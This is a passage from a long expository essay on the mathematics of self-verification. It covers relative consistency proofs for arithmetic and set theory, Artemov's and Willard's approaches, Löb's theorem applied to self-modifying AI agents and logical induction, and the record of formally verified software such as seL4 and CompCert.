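In 1932 and 1933, Gödel and Gentzen independently found a different way to justify PA. They started from Heyting arithmetic (HA), which has the same axioms as PA but uses a weaker, intuitionistic logic based on Brouwer's ideas. HA does not assume that every statement is either true or false, and a proof in HA that something exists has to provide an example.

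Their translation replaces "there is an x with property A" with "not every x lacks property A", and treats "or" in a similar way. HA proves the translation of every theorem of PA. The translation leaves the equation 0 = 1 unchanged, so a proof of it in PA would become a proof of it in HA, and PA is therefore consistent if HA is.

This surprised Hilbert's school, which had thought that indirect proofs of existence were what needed securing in arithmetic. The translation showed that adding such proofs to HA creates no new risk of contradiction, and that HA goes beyond finitary reasoning. In February 1933 Gentzen wrote to Arend Heyting, after whom HA is named, that the result secured classical arithmetic for anyone who accepted the intuitionistic position. He still wanted a consistency proof for HA from a more evident starting point.

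In 1958 Gödel published another reduction, the functional interpretation, which he had presented in lectures at Yale in 1941. It uses a system, T, whose objects are computable functions that may take other functions as inputs. Suppose PA proves that for every x there is a y such that R(x, y), where R is a relation we can check by calculation. The interpretation extracts from the proof a function that calculates y from x, and T proves, without using "for all" or "there exists", that the function works. PA is therefore consistent if T is. T is not finitary either, since its functions are infinite objects. But versions of the interpretation are useful in proof mining, which extracts explicit bounds from ordinary mathematical proofs.

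In set theory, mathematicians wanted to know whether controversial axioms could introduce a contradiction. One was the axiom of choice, which lets them pick one member from each set in any collection of nonempty sets. Another was the continuum hypothesis, the claim that no infinite size lies between that of the natural numbers and that of the real numbers. In 1938 Gödel described a restricted universe, built in stages, that admits only sets definable from those already built. The standard axioms without choice, called ZF, are enough to prove that each ZF axiom holds in this universe, as do the axiom of choice and the continuum hypothesis. Any contradiction derived from ZF with these two added could therefore be turned into a contradiction in ZF alone.

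In 1963 Paul Cohen introduced forcing, a method that adds new sets to a model of set theory. He added enough real numbers to make the continuum hypothesis false in the resulting model. So if ZF is consistent, ZF with the axiom of choice neither proves nor refutes the hypothesis.

These results give no reason to think that ZF is consistent, but they show that adding the axioms does not increase the risk of inconsistency. Rathjen and Toppel (2019) point out in *On Relating Theories* that Gödel's construction also shows that every sentence of ordinary arithmetic provable in ZF with choice and the continuum hypothesis is provable in ZF alone. A number theorist can therefore use both axioms to prove such a sentence, knowing that it can also be proved without them.

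### Proof-theoretic reduction and Feferman's program

Feferman and Sieg defined proof-theoretic reducibility, a general notion that covers many of these results. Take two theories, S and T, and a class of sentences in their common language that includes simple equations such as 0 = 1. S is proof-theoretically reducible to T for that class if there is a primitive recursive function f such that PRA proves that whenever x codes a proof in S of a sentence in the class, f(x) codes a proof in T of the same sentence. Because the class includes 0 = 1, such a reduction shows that S is consistent if T is. Sieg's conversion of WKL₀ proofs into PRA proofs has this form.

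Feferman later used a looser definition, in which T itself proves that the conversion works. Rathjen and Toppel prefer the stricter one because it lets them chain reductions. If S reduces to T and T reduces to U, then S reduces to U. They report that reductions found in practice meet the stricter standard anyway.

They also compare this notion with interpretation, in which one theory translates the basic terms of another and proves the translated axioms. Hilbert's proof for geometry worked this way. But PA can also interpret PA plus the statement "PA is inconsistent". That theory proves that a search for a contradiction in PA eventually succeeds, which is false if PA is consistent. So one theory can interpret another that proves false statements about which programs halt.

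Feferman's *Hilbert's program relativized; Proof-theoretical and foundational reductions* (1988) organized the known reductions around a wider set of aims than Hilbert's. The relativized program takes theories that seem to need a generous view of what mathematics may assume and reduces them to theories that can be justified on a stricter view. Reducing PA to HA, for example, shows that an intuitionist's assumptions are enough to secure classical arithmetic. Feferman's own system W can express much of modern analysis, including the part that scientific theories use, and it reduces to PA, so a person who accepts only countable infinities can use W safely.

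The program has also reached much stronger theories. Rathjen and Toppel describe the reduction of a large part of second-order arithmetic to a constructive theory developed by Per Martin-Löf. They conclude that almost all theorems of ordinary mathematics of the form "for every natural number x there is a natural number y" are constructively true.

### Are these results part of Hilbert's program?

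Simpson and Feferman spoke at the same symposium on Hilbert's program and disagreed about what to call such results. Simpson argued that Hilbert had insisted on finitary reasoning because it has a clear physical meaning and all scientific thought depends on it. He excluded Gentzen's ordinals, Gödel's functionals and Feferman's predicative systems because they lack that status, though he granted their "great scientific value". In *Relative consistency and accessible domains*, Sieg instead called the reductive work a "far-reaching generalization" of Hilbert's program.

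Simpson seems right about what Hilbert wanted, but Feferman acknowledged that his own aims went beyond Hilbert's. Their disagreement was mainly about terminology. A reduction to Heyting arithmetic (HA) may give an intuitionist exactly the reassurance they wanted, even if it is worthless to a strict finitist.

In *Proof-Theoretic Reduction as a Philosopher's Tool*, Hofweber (2000) asks whether reductions tell us anything about what mathematics is. Reducing a theory of real numbers to PA shows neither that real numbers are natural numbers nor that the theory is merely a tool for proving facts about natural numbers, although it could be used as one. Hofweber allows that a reduction can show that a justification needs fewer assumptions than people thought, but he sees a further role for reductions only on certain philosophical views. Suppose arithmetic is objectively true, while another branch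 of mathematics describes objects that people have merely stipulated. A proof in arithmetic that the branch is consistent would then guarantee that the stipulations make sense.

### Is Gentzen's proof circular?

Chow argues that Gentzen's assumptions are not stronger than PA as a whole, in reply to the objection that someone who doubts PA has even more reason to doubt Gentzen's proof. PA cannot prove the assumption about ε₀, but PRA with that assumption lacks PA's induction for formulas with arbitrarily many alternations of "for all" and "there exists", so neither system contains the other.

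A proof of T's consistency that relied on Kreisel's ordering would be circular, because the only reason to believe that the ordering has no endless descent is that T is consistent. The assumption about ε₀, however, has independent support from an inductive argument about how deeply the lists are nested, which one can follow without thinking about PA.

In a 2010 lecture, Fields medalist Vladimir Voevodsky objected that Gentzen had treated the induction principle in his consistency proof for Peano arithmetic (PA) as self-evident, although Gödel's theorem shows that the usual induction techniques cannot prove it. Chow points out that Gentzen did argue for the principle, and that mathematicians accept Robertson and Seymour's graph minor theorem, whose proof uses much stronger induction. If Voevodsky meant that a consistency proof must use a system weaker than the one it proves consistent, his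 objection would rule out every consistency proof for PA. But one can reasonably doubt that the argument for the principle is finitary.

Whether Gentzen's proof adds confidence therefore depends on what a person doubted beforehand. It adds little for someone who has a clear idea of the natural numbers, because that person already has a much shorter proof: the axioms of PA are true of those numbers, and a contradiction cannot be true of anything. It is more useful to someone who is unsure whether complicated statements about all numbers have a definite meaning, but who finds the argument about nested lists convincing.

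Even someone who rejects the assumption learns from the proof that a contradiction in PA would give us a program that lists smaller and smaller ordinals below ε₀ forever. PRA proves this, so anyone who thinks PA is inconsistent has to accept that such a program exists. *From Boolean Valued Analysis to Quantum Set Theory* (2021) recounts that the Bourbaki group of mathematicians called the certainty of Gentzen's proof "essentially a matter of personal psychology". That seems fair for the assumption that no such program exists, but not for the reduction of PA's consistency to that assumption, which is provable in PRA.

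### Did mathematicians need these proofs?

Working mathematicians' trust in arithmetic does not seem to have depended on consistency proofs. No survey settles the matter, but Chow observes that most mathematicians cannot state the axioms of standard set theory precisely, and Hofweber notes that few people doubt that ZF is consistent, though it has no finitary consistency proof. When the paradoxes showed that earlier reasoning about sets was inconsistent, mathematicians revised that reasoning but kept using sets. Chow expects they would respond similarly to a contradiction in PA. Rathjen reports that most proof theorists no longer see themselves as pursuing consistency proofs.

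Gentzen's proof has not persuaded every doubter either. In 2011 the Princeton mathematician Edward Nelson announced that even a small part of PRA was inconsistent. Daniel Tausk and Terence Tao independently found a fatal error, and Nelson withdrew the claim, but he still called the consistency of PA an open problem.

Harvey Friedman has tried to base the case for PA on mathematics that people already use. In 2015 he announced on a mailing list that if PA were inconsistent, then a weak base system combined with a familiar theorem of analysis would be inconsistent too. The theorem states that every bounded infinite sequence of fractions has a subsequence whose terms get arbitrarily close to one another. Friedman's argument is meant for mathematicians who find induction up to ε₀ unnatural but would never doubt a textbook theorem. It would not help a finitist, because it uses infinite sets.

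## What can a system still establish about itself?

Gentzen proved PA consistent by assuming something that PA cannot prove. Without any such assumption, PA can still prove limited statements about its own consistency. For any finite set of its axioms, it can prove that the set is consistent, and for any given length, it can prove that no shorter proof ends in a contradiction. But if PA is consistent, it cannot prove the general statement that no proof of any length ends in a contradiction. Some logicians argue that the limited results already amount to a consistency proof, and others have weakened arithmetic until a theory can prove its own consistency. A group of AI researchers has tried replacing proof with degrees of belief.

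### One fragment at a time

PA has a separate induction axiom for every property its language can express, so it has infinitely many axioms, but any single proof uses only finitely many. In 1952 Andrzej Mostowski proved that PA proves the consistency of each finite set of its axioms.

PA cannot prove its own consistency by arguing that its axioms are true, because no formula of arithmetic defines truth for every arithmetical sentence. It can, however, define truth for sentences up to any fixed complexity, measured by how often "for all" and "there exists" alternate. A finite set of axioms has a maximum complexity. Proofs from those axioms may use more complex formulas, but Gentzen had shown how to rewrite the proofs without them. PA can then show, line by line, that everything in the rewritten proof is true.

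More complex axioms need more induction. Artemov (2025) points out in *Non-Compact Proofs* that the induction axioms used in Mostowski's argument grow with the fragment, so the separate results never combine into a single PA proof. Mostowski's theorem also implies that no finite set of axioms is equivalent to PA, since PA would then prove its own consistency.

### The length of the proofs

Consistency can also be divided by proof length. Let Con(T, n) be the statement that no proof of a contradiction in T has n symbols or fewer. If T is consistent, even a very weak theory proves each Con(T, n) by listing and checking every candidate proof. Freund and Pakhomov (2017) note in *Short Proofs for Slow Consistency* that the number of candidates is exponential in n. With an alphabet of 20 symbols, there are about 10¹³⁰ strings of length 100, so this method is useless for any proof of realistic size.

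Harvey Friedman asked in 1979 whether T has much shorter proofs of these statements, and showed that for some ε > 0, every proof of Con(T, n) in T has at least n^ε symbols. Pavel Pudlák later proved that a large class of theories, including PA and the set theory ZF, have proofs whose length is polynomial in n. *Incompleteness in the finite domain* (Pudlák, 2016) explains both arguments. The upper bound again uses partial definitions of truth. A proof with n symbols contains only formulas of limited complexity, so T can prove that every line of such a proof is true without inspecting the candidates one at a time.

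Friedman's bound comes from a finite version of Gödel's sentence, equivalent to "this sentence has no proof in T of n symbols or fewer". The sentence is true, so any proof of it in T must have more than n symbols. Since T can derive it from a finite consistency statement in a few steps, that statement cannot have a very short proof either.

The second incompleteness theorem follows from this bound. If T proved the general statement "for every n, Con(T, n)", it could prove each instance by substituting n. Since n can be written in about log n digits, these proofs would grow only as fast as log n, and for large n they would be shorter than Friedman's bound allows.

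These proofs do little to reassure someone who doubts T, because they use T. Chow considers a skeptic who cares only about contradictions short enough for someone to find. A proof of Con(PA, n) in a weaker system she accepts could persuade her to stop looking, but only if the proof were not much longer than the contradictions it excludes. Pudlák conjectures that if T proves the consistency of S, no polynomial bounds the length of the proofs of Con(T, n) in S. If he is right, any proof the skeptic accepts would exclude only contradictions much shorter than the proof itself.

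*Toward a Characterization of Simulation Between Arithmetic Theories* (2026) still treats the conjecture as open. Proving it would also prove P ≠ NP, a famous open problem in computer science. The conjecture does not extend to every theory stronger than S. Freund and Pakhomov strengthened PA with a "slow" consistency statement, which PA cannot prove, and showed that PA still has polynomial proofs of the finite consistency statements for the stronger theory.

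### Every instance and the general statement

The gap between proving each instance and proving the general statement does not depend on proof length. *Uniformity of Consistency in Arithmetic and Gödel's Second Incompleteness Theorem* (Grobner, 2026) describes this gap by starting with a consistent theory T and adding the false statement that some number codes a proof of 0 = 1 in T, along with every true statement of the form "n does not code such a proof", for n = 0, 1, 2 and so on. The resulting theory is consistent, although it looks contradictory. Any contradiction would use only finitely many of the added true statements, which T already proves by calculation. T would therefore refute the false statement and so prove its own consistency, which Gödel's second theorem rules out.

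Gödel's 1929 theorem implies that this odd theory has a model. Some element of the model counts as the code of a proof of 0 = 1, but it is larger than all the ordinary numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. Logicians call such elements nonstandard. They don't correspond to any proof that anyone could write down, but T cannot rule them out.

### Artemov's proposal

Sergei Artemov, a logician at the City University of New York, concludes that logicians have been trying to prove the wrong statement. Hilbert wanted to know that no actual proof ends in a contradiction, but the formula Con(PA) also rules out nonstandard codes of such proofs. *Provability of Consistency* (Artemov, 2026) instead treats consistency as the infinite list of statements "0 does not code a proof of 0 = 1", "1 does not code a proof of 0 = 1", and so on. Artemov proves the list with a program, the selector, that writes out a PA proof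 of any given statement in it, and a single PA proof that the selector always succeeds.

Given a number d that codes a PA proof, Artemov's selector finds the most complex formula in the proof and takes a definition of truth that covers formulas of that complexity. It then builds a PA proof that every line of d is true, and therefore that 0 = 1 is not one of them. Artemov says that mathematicians reason like this all the time. To show that the product of two polynomials is a polynomial, they give a formula for its coefficients, and arithmetic can prove the formula correct for any particular pair.

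Gödel's theorem does not forbid such a proof, because the selector uses more axioms for more complicated inputs. Elijah Gadsby observed that if one finite set of axioms were enough for all the selector's proofs, PA could derive Con(PA) from them. PA proves that whatever follows from a fixed finite set of its axioms is true.

The logician Richard Kimberly Heck at first doubted that PA could carry out the argument, objecting in *Provability of Consistency* (2019) that it needs a truth definition for variable n, which PA lacks. But the selector only has to write out a different definition for each input, and within days Heck agreed that PA proves the selector can always do so. The dispute since then has been about whether this counts as proving consistency. Chow, in *Forward: Provability of Consistency* (2019), thought that logicians had long known constructions of this kind and saw no new philosophical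 insight in this one.

Heck then raised a more serious objection in *Notes on "Artemov Consistency"* (2019). A weak theory of arithmetic proves the following about every theory T that includes basic arithmetic: for each number n, T proves that n does not code a proof of 0 = 1 in T. This holds even when T is PA with 0 = 1 as an extra axiom. If n does not code such a proof, T can verify this by calculation. If n does code one, T is inconsistent and proves everything, including the statement that n codes no such proof. Since inconsistent theories also have this property, it cannot be consistency.

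Artemov replied that Heck had misread him and that he had himself rejected the property Heck described. He requires the selector to come from an informal mathematical proof that T is consistent, which excludes Heck's trick. Artemov grants that this requirement calls for a judgment that can't be reduced to a formal rule. The usual view also requires such a judgment when it accepts Con(PA) as expressing consistency and rejects contrived substitutes that PA can prove.

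That is a reasonable answer to Heck, but it relies on the informal proof to be persuasive, and somebody who doubts PA has no reason to accept an argument that uses all of PA's induction axioms. Gadsby (2025), in *Properties of Selector Proofs*, takes no side but proves a theorem that shows this limitation. Leaving aside Artemov's informal requirement, a theory T has a selector proof of the consistency of a theory W exactly when T proves "if T is consistent, then W is consistent". When W is T itself, that implication is trivial. A selector proof therefore gives a relative guarantee that assumes the consistency of the theory in use. It also follows that PA has no selector proof of the consistency of PA + Con(PA), as Taishi Kurahashi and Morgan Sinclaire had each noticed.

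Grobner extends Artemov's construction to ZF and takes a middle position. He thinks selectors reveal a kind of uniformity between proving scattered instances and proving the general statement, but he does not think they challenge Gödel's theorem. That seems the best reading. Artemov also claims to have removed a logical barrier to AI systems that verify themselves. But anyone can check whether a finished proof ends in 0 = 1 by reading its last line. To rely on proofs it has not yet seen, a machine needs a general statement about them, which the selector does not supply.

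### Willard's weak theories

The computer scientist Dan Willard kept the general statement and gave up some arithmetic instead. *A Detailed Examination of Methods for Unifying, Simplifying and Extending Several Results* (Willard, 2011) brings together his work on theories that prove their own consistency. These theories can express facts about multiplication, such as 3 × 4 = 12, but they cannot prove that every pair of numbers has a product.

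This matters because multiplication produces large numbers much faster than addition does. Starting from 2, squaring n times gives a number with more than 2ⁿ binary digits, while doubling n times gives one with only n + 2. To carry out Gödel's argument about itself, a theory has to prove that codes for much longer proofs exist. Willard's theories prove that any two numbers have a sum, but addition alone does not produce large enough codes.

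Each of Willard's theories has an axiom, built by Gödel's diagonal method, stating that no contradiction follows from the theory's axioms, including this one. The theory can therefore prove its own consistency in one line, but the proof gives no reason to believe that the theory is consistent. In most theories, such an axiom would itself produce a contradiction. Willard's achievement was to prove, from outside his theories, that it does not produce one in them.

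He also had to restrict the kind of proof. His theories with addition prove their own consistency for semantic tableaux, a method that breaks a statement into its parts and never reuses a lemma. Proving it for ordinary proofs would require a weaker theory. Robert Solovay, extending a theorem of Pudlák's, showed that a consistent theory with the usual basic laws of arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency for ordinary proofs if it proves that every number has a successor.

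Computers can check proofs in Willard's theories like any other proofs, and the theories can include many of PA's general theorems as axioms. But they cannot prove that two numbers always have a product, which makes them poorly suited to reasoning about most programs.

### Löb's theorem and trust in successors

For a system, proving its own consistency is the simplest case of proving that its proofs can be trusted. In 1955 Martin Löb showed that a theory T like PA can prove "if T proves A, then A" only when T already proves A.

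Löb's theorem follows from the second incompleteness theorem. Suppose T proves "if T proves A, then A". Adding the negation of A to T gives a theory that proves that T does not prove A, which amounts to proving its own consistency. By the second incompleteness theorem, this larger theory is inconsistent, so T proves A. When A is 0 = 1, Löb's theorem reduces to the second incompleteness theorem.

*Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) applied Löb's theorem to a machine that redesigns itself. The work was done with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organization that studies the risks of advanced AI. In a simple version of the model, an agent acts only when it has a proof in the theory T that the action serves its goal. It considers building a successor that follows the same rule, also using T. The agent can prove that if the successor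 takes an action b, then T proves that b serves the goal. To approve the successor, the agent must infer from the existence of such a proof that b does serve the goal. By Löb's theorem, T allows that inference only where it already proves that b serves the goal. The agent would therefore have to work out all its successor's decisions in advance, which defeats the purpose of building one.

An agent can trust a successor that uses a weaker theory if its own theory proves the weaker one sound, but then each generation has a weaker theory than the one before. Mostowski's method offers a restricted guarantee to an agent that uses PA, because PA proves the soundness of any fixed finite fragment of itself. A successor can also hand over its proof. Gödel noticed in 1938 that PA proves "if m codes a proof of A, then A" for each particular number m and sentence A, so the agent can accept any proof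 it is given, but it cannot approve all proofs in advance.

### Probability in place of truth

Tarski proved in the 1930s that a consistent theory like PA has no formula True(x) for which it proves "True(code of A) if and only if A" for every sentence A of its language. If there were one, Gödel's diagonal method would give a sentence L that the theory proves equivalent to "L is not true", and the theory would contradict itself. An agent reasoning in such a theory therefore can't use such a formula to say "everything I prove is true", which might have let it avoid the problem.

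In 2013 Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász found what MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) called a "loophole" in Tarski's theorem. They replaced truth with a probability P and added a symbol for P to the language so that sentences could mention their own probabilities. They required that whenever the probability of a sentence A lies strictly between two fractions a and b, P assigns probability 1 to the statement that it does. They proved that for any consistent starting theory, some P meets this condition, obeys the laws of probability and gives every axiom probability 1.

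To see how this P avoids the liar paradox, let L be a sentence equivalent to "the probability of L is less than 1/2". If P gave L a probability below 1/2, it would assign probability 1 to that fact, and so to L, which is a contradiction. If P gave L a probability above 1/2, it would assign probability 1 to that fact, and so probability 0 to L, which is also a contradiction. The probability of L must therefore be exactly 1/2. P assigns probability 1 to the statement that this value lies between 0.499 and 0.501, or within any narrower range around 1/2, but only probability 1/2 to the statement that it lies below 1/2. The language can thus describe its own probabilities to within any error greater than zero, but not exactly.

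However, no program can compute P. The existence proof uses a fixed-point theorem, which does not construct the probabilities, and a better proof would not make them computable. If a program could approximate them to any desired accuracy, it could go through the sentences of arithmetic one by one and add to PA either the sentence or its negation, whichever was still likely enough given the earlier choices. The program would produce a consistent and complete extension of PA, which Rosser's strengthening of Gödel's first theorem rules out.

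### Logical induction

A computable reasoner cannot start out knowing all the consequences of its axioms. In *Logical Induction* (2016), Garrabrant and colleagues designed one that assigns probabilities to mathematical sentences and revises them each day as a theorem prover produces new proofs. They treated each probability as the price of a bet that pays 1 if the sentence is true. The reasoner, called a logical inductor, sets its prices so that no polynomial-time trading strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss.

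On day n, a logical inductor for PA assigns a probability to the finite consistency statement that no proof of a contradiction in PA has f(n) symbols or fewer, where f is any computable function, however fast it grows. If PA is consistent, this probability approaches 1 as n increases. The probability is the price of a bet on the statement, so if it kept falling well below 1, a trader could buy the bet each time and collect once the theorem prover had proved the statement. The inductor therefore assigns a high probability long before anyone could check all the proofs of that length. The same holds for any other consistent theory, so if set theory is consistent, an inductor for PA can also assign a high probability to its having no proof of a contradiction up to any computable length.

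*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) explains that a logical inductor learns about halting in a similar way. Given an efficiently generated list of programs that never halt, it comes to expect that they will not halt within any computable time limit.

PA neither proves nor refutes the general statement, Con(PA), so the inductor's probability for it converges to a value strictly between 0 and 1. This confidence is also a graded guarantee that depends on PA's consistency, and it comes from a pattern in theorems rather than a measured failure rate.

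Agents that reason with probabilities may also be able to trust their successors. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a logical inductor comes to trust its own later probabilities, at least approximately. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) credit Stuart Armstrong with noticing that Löb's theorem does not prevent probabilistic agents from trusting their successors in the way it prevents agents that require proof. They also sketch conditions under which agents that maximize expected utility keep their properties over time.

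Unlike Christiano's P, a logical inductor is computable, and Garrabrant and colleagues give an explicit algorithm, though it is far too slow to use in practice. Their theorems also describe only the inductor's behavior in the limit, so they do not give the day on which its confidence becomes reliable.

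## How did program verification proceed despite undecidability?

When Church and Turing proved that no mechanical procedure settles every mathematical question, logicians already had procedures that settled every question in two theories, one about the natural numbers and one about the real numbers. Software engineers face the same limit. Rice's theorem shows that no verifier of program behavior can be sound, complete and certain to reach a verdict. Engineers have still proved important properties of large programs, including flight-control software, an operating system kernel and a compiler.

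### Two decidable theories

In 1929 Mojżesz Presburger found a procedure that decides whether any sentence about the natural numbers that uses addition but not multiplication is true. Such a sentence can still contain 3x, which abbreviates x + x + x. His method, quantifier elimination, replaces a formula containing "there exists" or "for all" with an equivalent one that has fewer of them. Once none are left, ordinary calculation decides the sentence.

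In the sentence "for every y there is an x such that 3x lies strictly between y and y + 4", the variable x can be eliminated. Every third number is a multiple of 3, so the first multiple above y must be y + 1, y + 2 or y + 3, all of which are below y + 4. The part beginning "there is an x" is therefore equivalent to "3 divides y + 1, y + 2 or y + 3", which does not contain x. Whether this holds depends only on the remainder when y is divided by 3, so checking y = 0, 1 and 2 is enough. Each case has a multiple of 3, so the sentence is true. If the upper limit were y + 3, the check would fail at y = 0, because no multiple of 3 lies strictly between 0 and 3.

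Eliminating x replaced one "there is" with three alternatives, and in a sentence with many nested quantifiers the alternatives multiply. Michael Fischer and Michael Rabin proved in 1974 that, for some constant c > 0, every decision procedure for Presburger's theory, not just this one, needs at least 2^(2^(cn)) steps on some sentences of length n. When cn is 10, this bound is already a 309-digit number.

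Alfred Tarski found a decision procedure for the real numbers with both addition and multiplication around 1930. In school algebra, for example, the statement "there is a real number x such that x² + bx + c = 0" is equivalent to b² − 4c ≥ 0, which does not mention x. Tarski showed how to eliminate x in this way from any combination of polynomial equations and inequalities. Multiplication does not make the theory undecidable because no formula in it picks out the whole numbers from among the reals, so the theory cannot describe the successive steps of a program.

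Tarski's theory also covers elementary geometry, through coordinates. Hilbert's goals were all achievable for this part of mathematics, since the theory is deductively complete, has a decision procedure, and can be proved consistent in PRA. *Hilbert's program and RCF* (Simpson 1999) discusses the consistency result and adds that much less mathematics can be developed in the theory than in WKL₀. Deciding the theory's sentences also takes a lot of computation. A standard algorithm, which George Collins published in 1975, divides space into regions where each polynomial keeps the same sign, and the number of regions can grow doubly exponentially with the number of variables.

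Verification tools mostly avoid these difficulties by keeping to formulas without nested quantifiers. Programs called SMT solvers combine decision procedures for several such theories and can often decide the many small formulas that arise in program verification.

### Analyzers that may answer "don't know"

One way to verify programs despite Rice's theorem is to give up completeness. In 1977 Patrick and Radhia Cousot introduced abstract interpretation, which runs a program on descriptions of sets of values instead of on particular values. The simplest descriptions are intervals.

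Suppose a program reads a number x between 0 and 10, sets y to 10 − x, and sets z to x + y. It then looks up position z in a table with positions 0 to 20 and divides 100 by z − 5. An interval analyzer records that x is in [0, 10], so y is also in [0, 10] and z is in [0, 20]. This proves that the table lookup is safe for every input. But z − 5 is in [−5, 15], which contains 0, so the analyzer warns of a possible division by zero. The warning is a false alarm, because z is always 10 and z − 5 is always 5. The analyzer cannot detect this because intervals do not record that y depends on x.

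Loops need another approximation. If a counter i starts at 0 and grows by 1 while it is below 1,000,000, following the intervals [0, 0], [0, 1], [0, 2] and so on would take a million rounds. When the upper end keeps growing, the analyzer jumps to "0 or more", a step called widening. It then uses the loop's condition to bring the upper end back down to 1,000,000. Widening ensures that the analysis finishes even if the program would run forever.

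An analyzer like this is a sound verifier if it approves only programs that raise no alarm. It would be more precise if it tracked sums of pairs of variables, because it could then infer that x + y = 10 and would no longer raise the false alarm. But the argument behind Rice's theorem shows that any sound analyzer that always finishes will raise false alarms on some other programs.

The Cousots and their colleagues in Paris built an analyzer called Astrée for safety-critical control software. In 2003 they used it to prove that the flight-control software of the Airbus A340, about 132,000 lines of C, contained no run-time errors such as division by zero. The analysis took less than two hours and raised no false alarms. They achieved this by designing Astrée for one family of programs, which used neither recursion nor dynamic memory allocation, and by adding special abstractions for the programs'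 digital filters. The proof rules out run-time errors but does not show that the software steers the aircraft correctly.

### Restricting the language

Another approach is to limit what programmers may write. In a typed language, the compiler gives each expression a type, such as number or text, and rejects the program if the types do not fit. It will reject a program that adds 1 to the word "cat", even if that line never runs. This too is a kind of false alarm, but the rules are simple and programmers know them in advance, so they can write programs that pass.

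Restricting a programming language more tightly gives stronger guarantees about its programs. If a language allows only primitive recursion, every program in it halts, but some computable functions that always halt cannot be written in it. Other questions about its programs remain undecidable, such as whether a given program outputs 0 for at least one input.

The programming language Rust uses types to prevent memory errors. At any moment, a piece of data can have several readers or one writer, but not both. Some useful components, including locks that let several threads share data, have to break this rule internally. Programmers mark this code "unsafe", which switches off some of the compiler's checks, so its safety needs a separate argument. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (Kan, Kan and Ertel, 2026) describes RustBelt, a project that produced the first formal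 safety proof for the core of Rust, including unsafe code in its standard library.

### Proofs about one program

No procedure can find a proof for every correct program, but checking a finished proof is a routine calculation. With a proof assistant such as Isabelle or Rocq (formerly Coq), a person builds a proof about a particular program, and the assistant's small kernel checks every step. Such proofs can cover much more detailed specifications than "no run-time errors".

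The best-known example is seL4, a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that controls access to memory and keeps programs apart. In *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2014) describe how they proved it correct in two stages. They first proved that a detailed design behaves only as an abstract specification allows, and then that the C code behaves only as the design allows. Any property proved of the specification also holds of the code if both stages preserve it. Later work extended the proofs to the compiled binary and to security properties, such as the guarantee that one program cannot alter another's data without permission.

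Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, counted 8,700 lines of C in the kernel and 200,000 lines of proof. The original proof covered 7,500 of the lines of C. Klein and colleagues put the effort at 2.2 person-years for the kernel and 20.5 for the correctness proof, including 9 for general tools. The total cost was $362 per line of code. They estimated that a team with the same tools and methods could repeat the work on a new kernel for $127 per line, though few people had the necessary skills. The industry rule of thumb was $1,000 per line for a less demanding certification level.

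Testing and use had exposed 16 defects in the kernel's C code before verification began in earnest, and verification exposed another 144. Many were typing mistakes or misreadings of the design, but some could have crashed the kernel or made it insecure. In one case, the hardware used the value 0xFF to signal that no interrupt was active, while one part of the code checked for zero.

Klein and colleagues still had to assume that the hardware, hand-written assembly code, startup code and cache management were correct. According to the seL4 project's website, nobody has found a functional defect in the verified code since the proof was completed in 2009. Over the same period, developers found small defects in every class of unverified code in the kernel, including the startup code and the assumptions about hardware. This record comes from the project itself, but the contrast is hard to explain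 unless the proof made a difference.

### Testing a verified compiler

Verifying C source code, as Astrée does, gives little protection if the compiler translates it wrongly. CompCert is a C compiler with a machine-checked proof that the compiled program behaves as the source program does. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs*, a 2026 article on verified software, puts the work at about 3 person-years and 42,000 lines of Rocq.

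In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Yang, Chen and colleagues tested CompCert and ten other compilers with Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs whose meaning the C standard fully defines. If one of these programs gives different results when compiled by two compilers, at least one compiler is wrong. Over three years they reported more than 325 bugs, and every compiler they tested both crashed and silently produced wrong code.

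Six of CompCert's errors were in its front end, which prepares the source code for the verified stages and was itself unverified at the time. One made the compiler mishandle a comparison with −1, so that the result was 0 instead of 1. Two more errors came from an incomplete description of the PowerPC processor, which omitted the requirement that a certain number fit into 16 bits. The proof was therefore correct only for the processor as described. The assembler, which runs after the compiler, caught this mistake.

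The main developer then extended the verified part of CompCert. By early 2011, after about six years of processor time spent on testing, CompCert was the only compiler tested in which Csmith could find no wrong-code errors. Csmith is particularly good at finding errors in the optimizing stages, where all the other compilers had them. At the time, it did not generate programs with floating-point numbers or recursion, so the tests did not cover how CompCert handles those.

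### Where the remaining bugs were

The most direct study of verified software is *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017). Over more than eight months, it examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three research prototypes of systems in which several computers keep copies of the same data. It found 16 bugs, none in the verified protocols that keep the copies consistent.

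Eleven bugs were in the "shim layer", the unverified code that connects a verified program to the network and the disk. Verdi's developers had assumed that one read from the network would return a client's whole request, so the server crashed when only part of it arrived. Chapar's proof assumed a reliable network, but Chapar's servers communicated by a method that can lose or duplicate messages. A duplicated message could overwrite newer data with older data.

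Two bugs were in specifications. IronFleet's specification did not require the system to carry out each request exactly once, so a system could be proved to meet it without doing so. The last three bugs were in the verification tools, and two of these could cause a tool to approve incorrect programs.

All 16 bugs were at the boundary between the verified code and everything else, in components of only a few hundred lines. Fonseca and colleagues therefore built a testing tool aimed at this boundary, which can detect 13 of the 16. The study covered only three prototypes and did not look for bugs in operating systems or hardware, but its findings agree with the experience of seL4 and CompCert. In all these cases the proofs were reliable about what they covered, and the errors were in the specification, the unverified parts or the assumptions about the environment.

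### The cost of proof in 2025 and 2026

High costs kept this kind of verification rare. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, calculated that seL4 needed 23 lines of proof and half a person-day for every line of code, and argued that for most software, bugs cost less than the proofs that would prevent them. He predicted that AI would change this. Proof assistants are well suited to AI because their kernels check every step, so whoever writes a proof need not be reliable.

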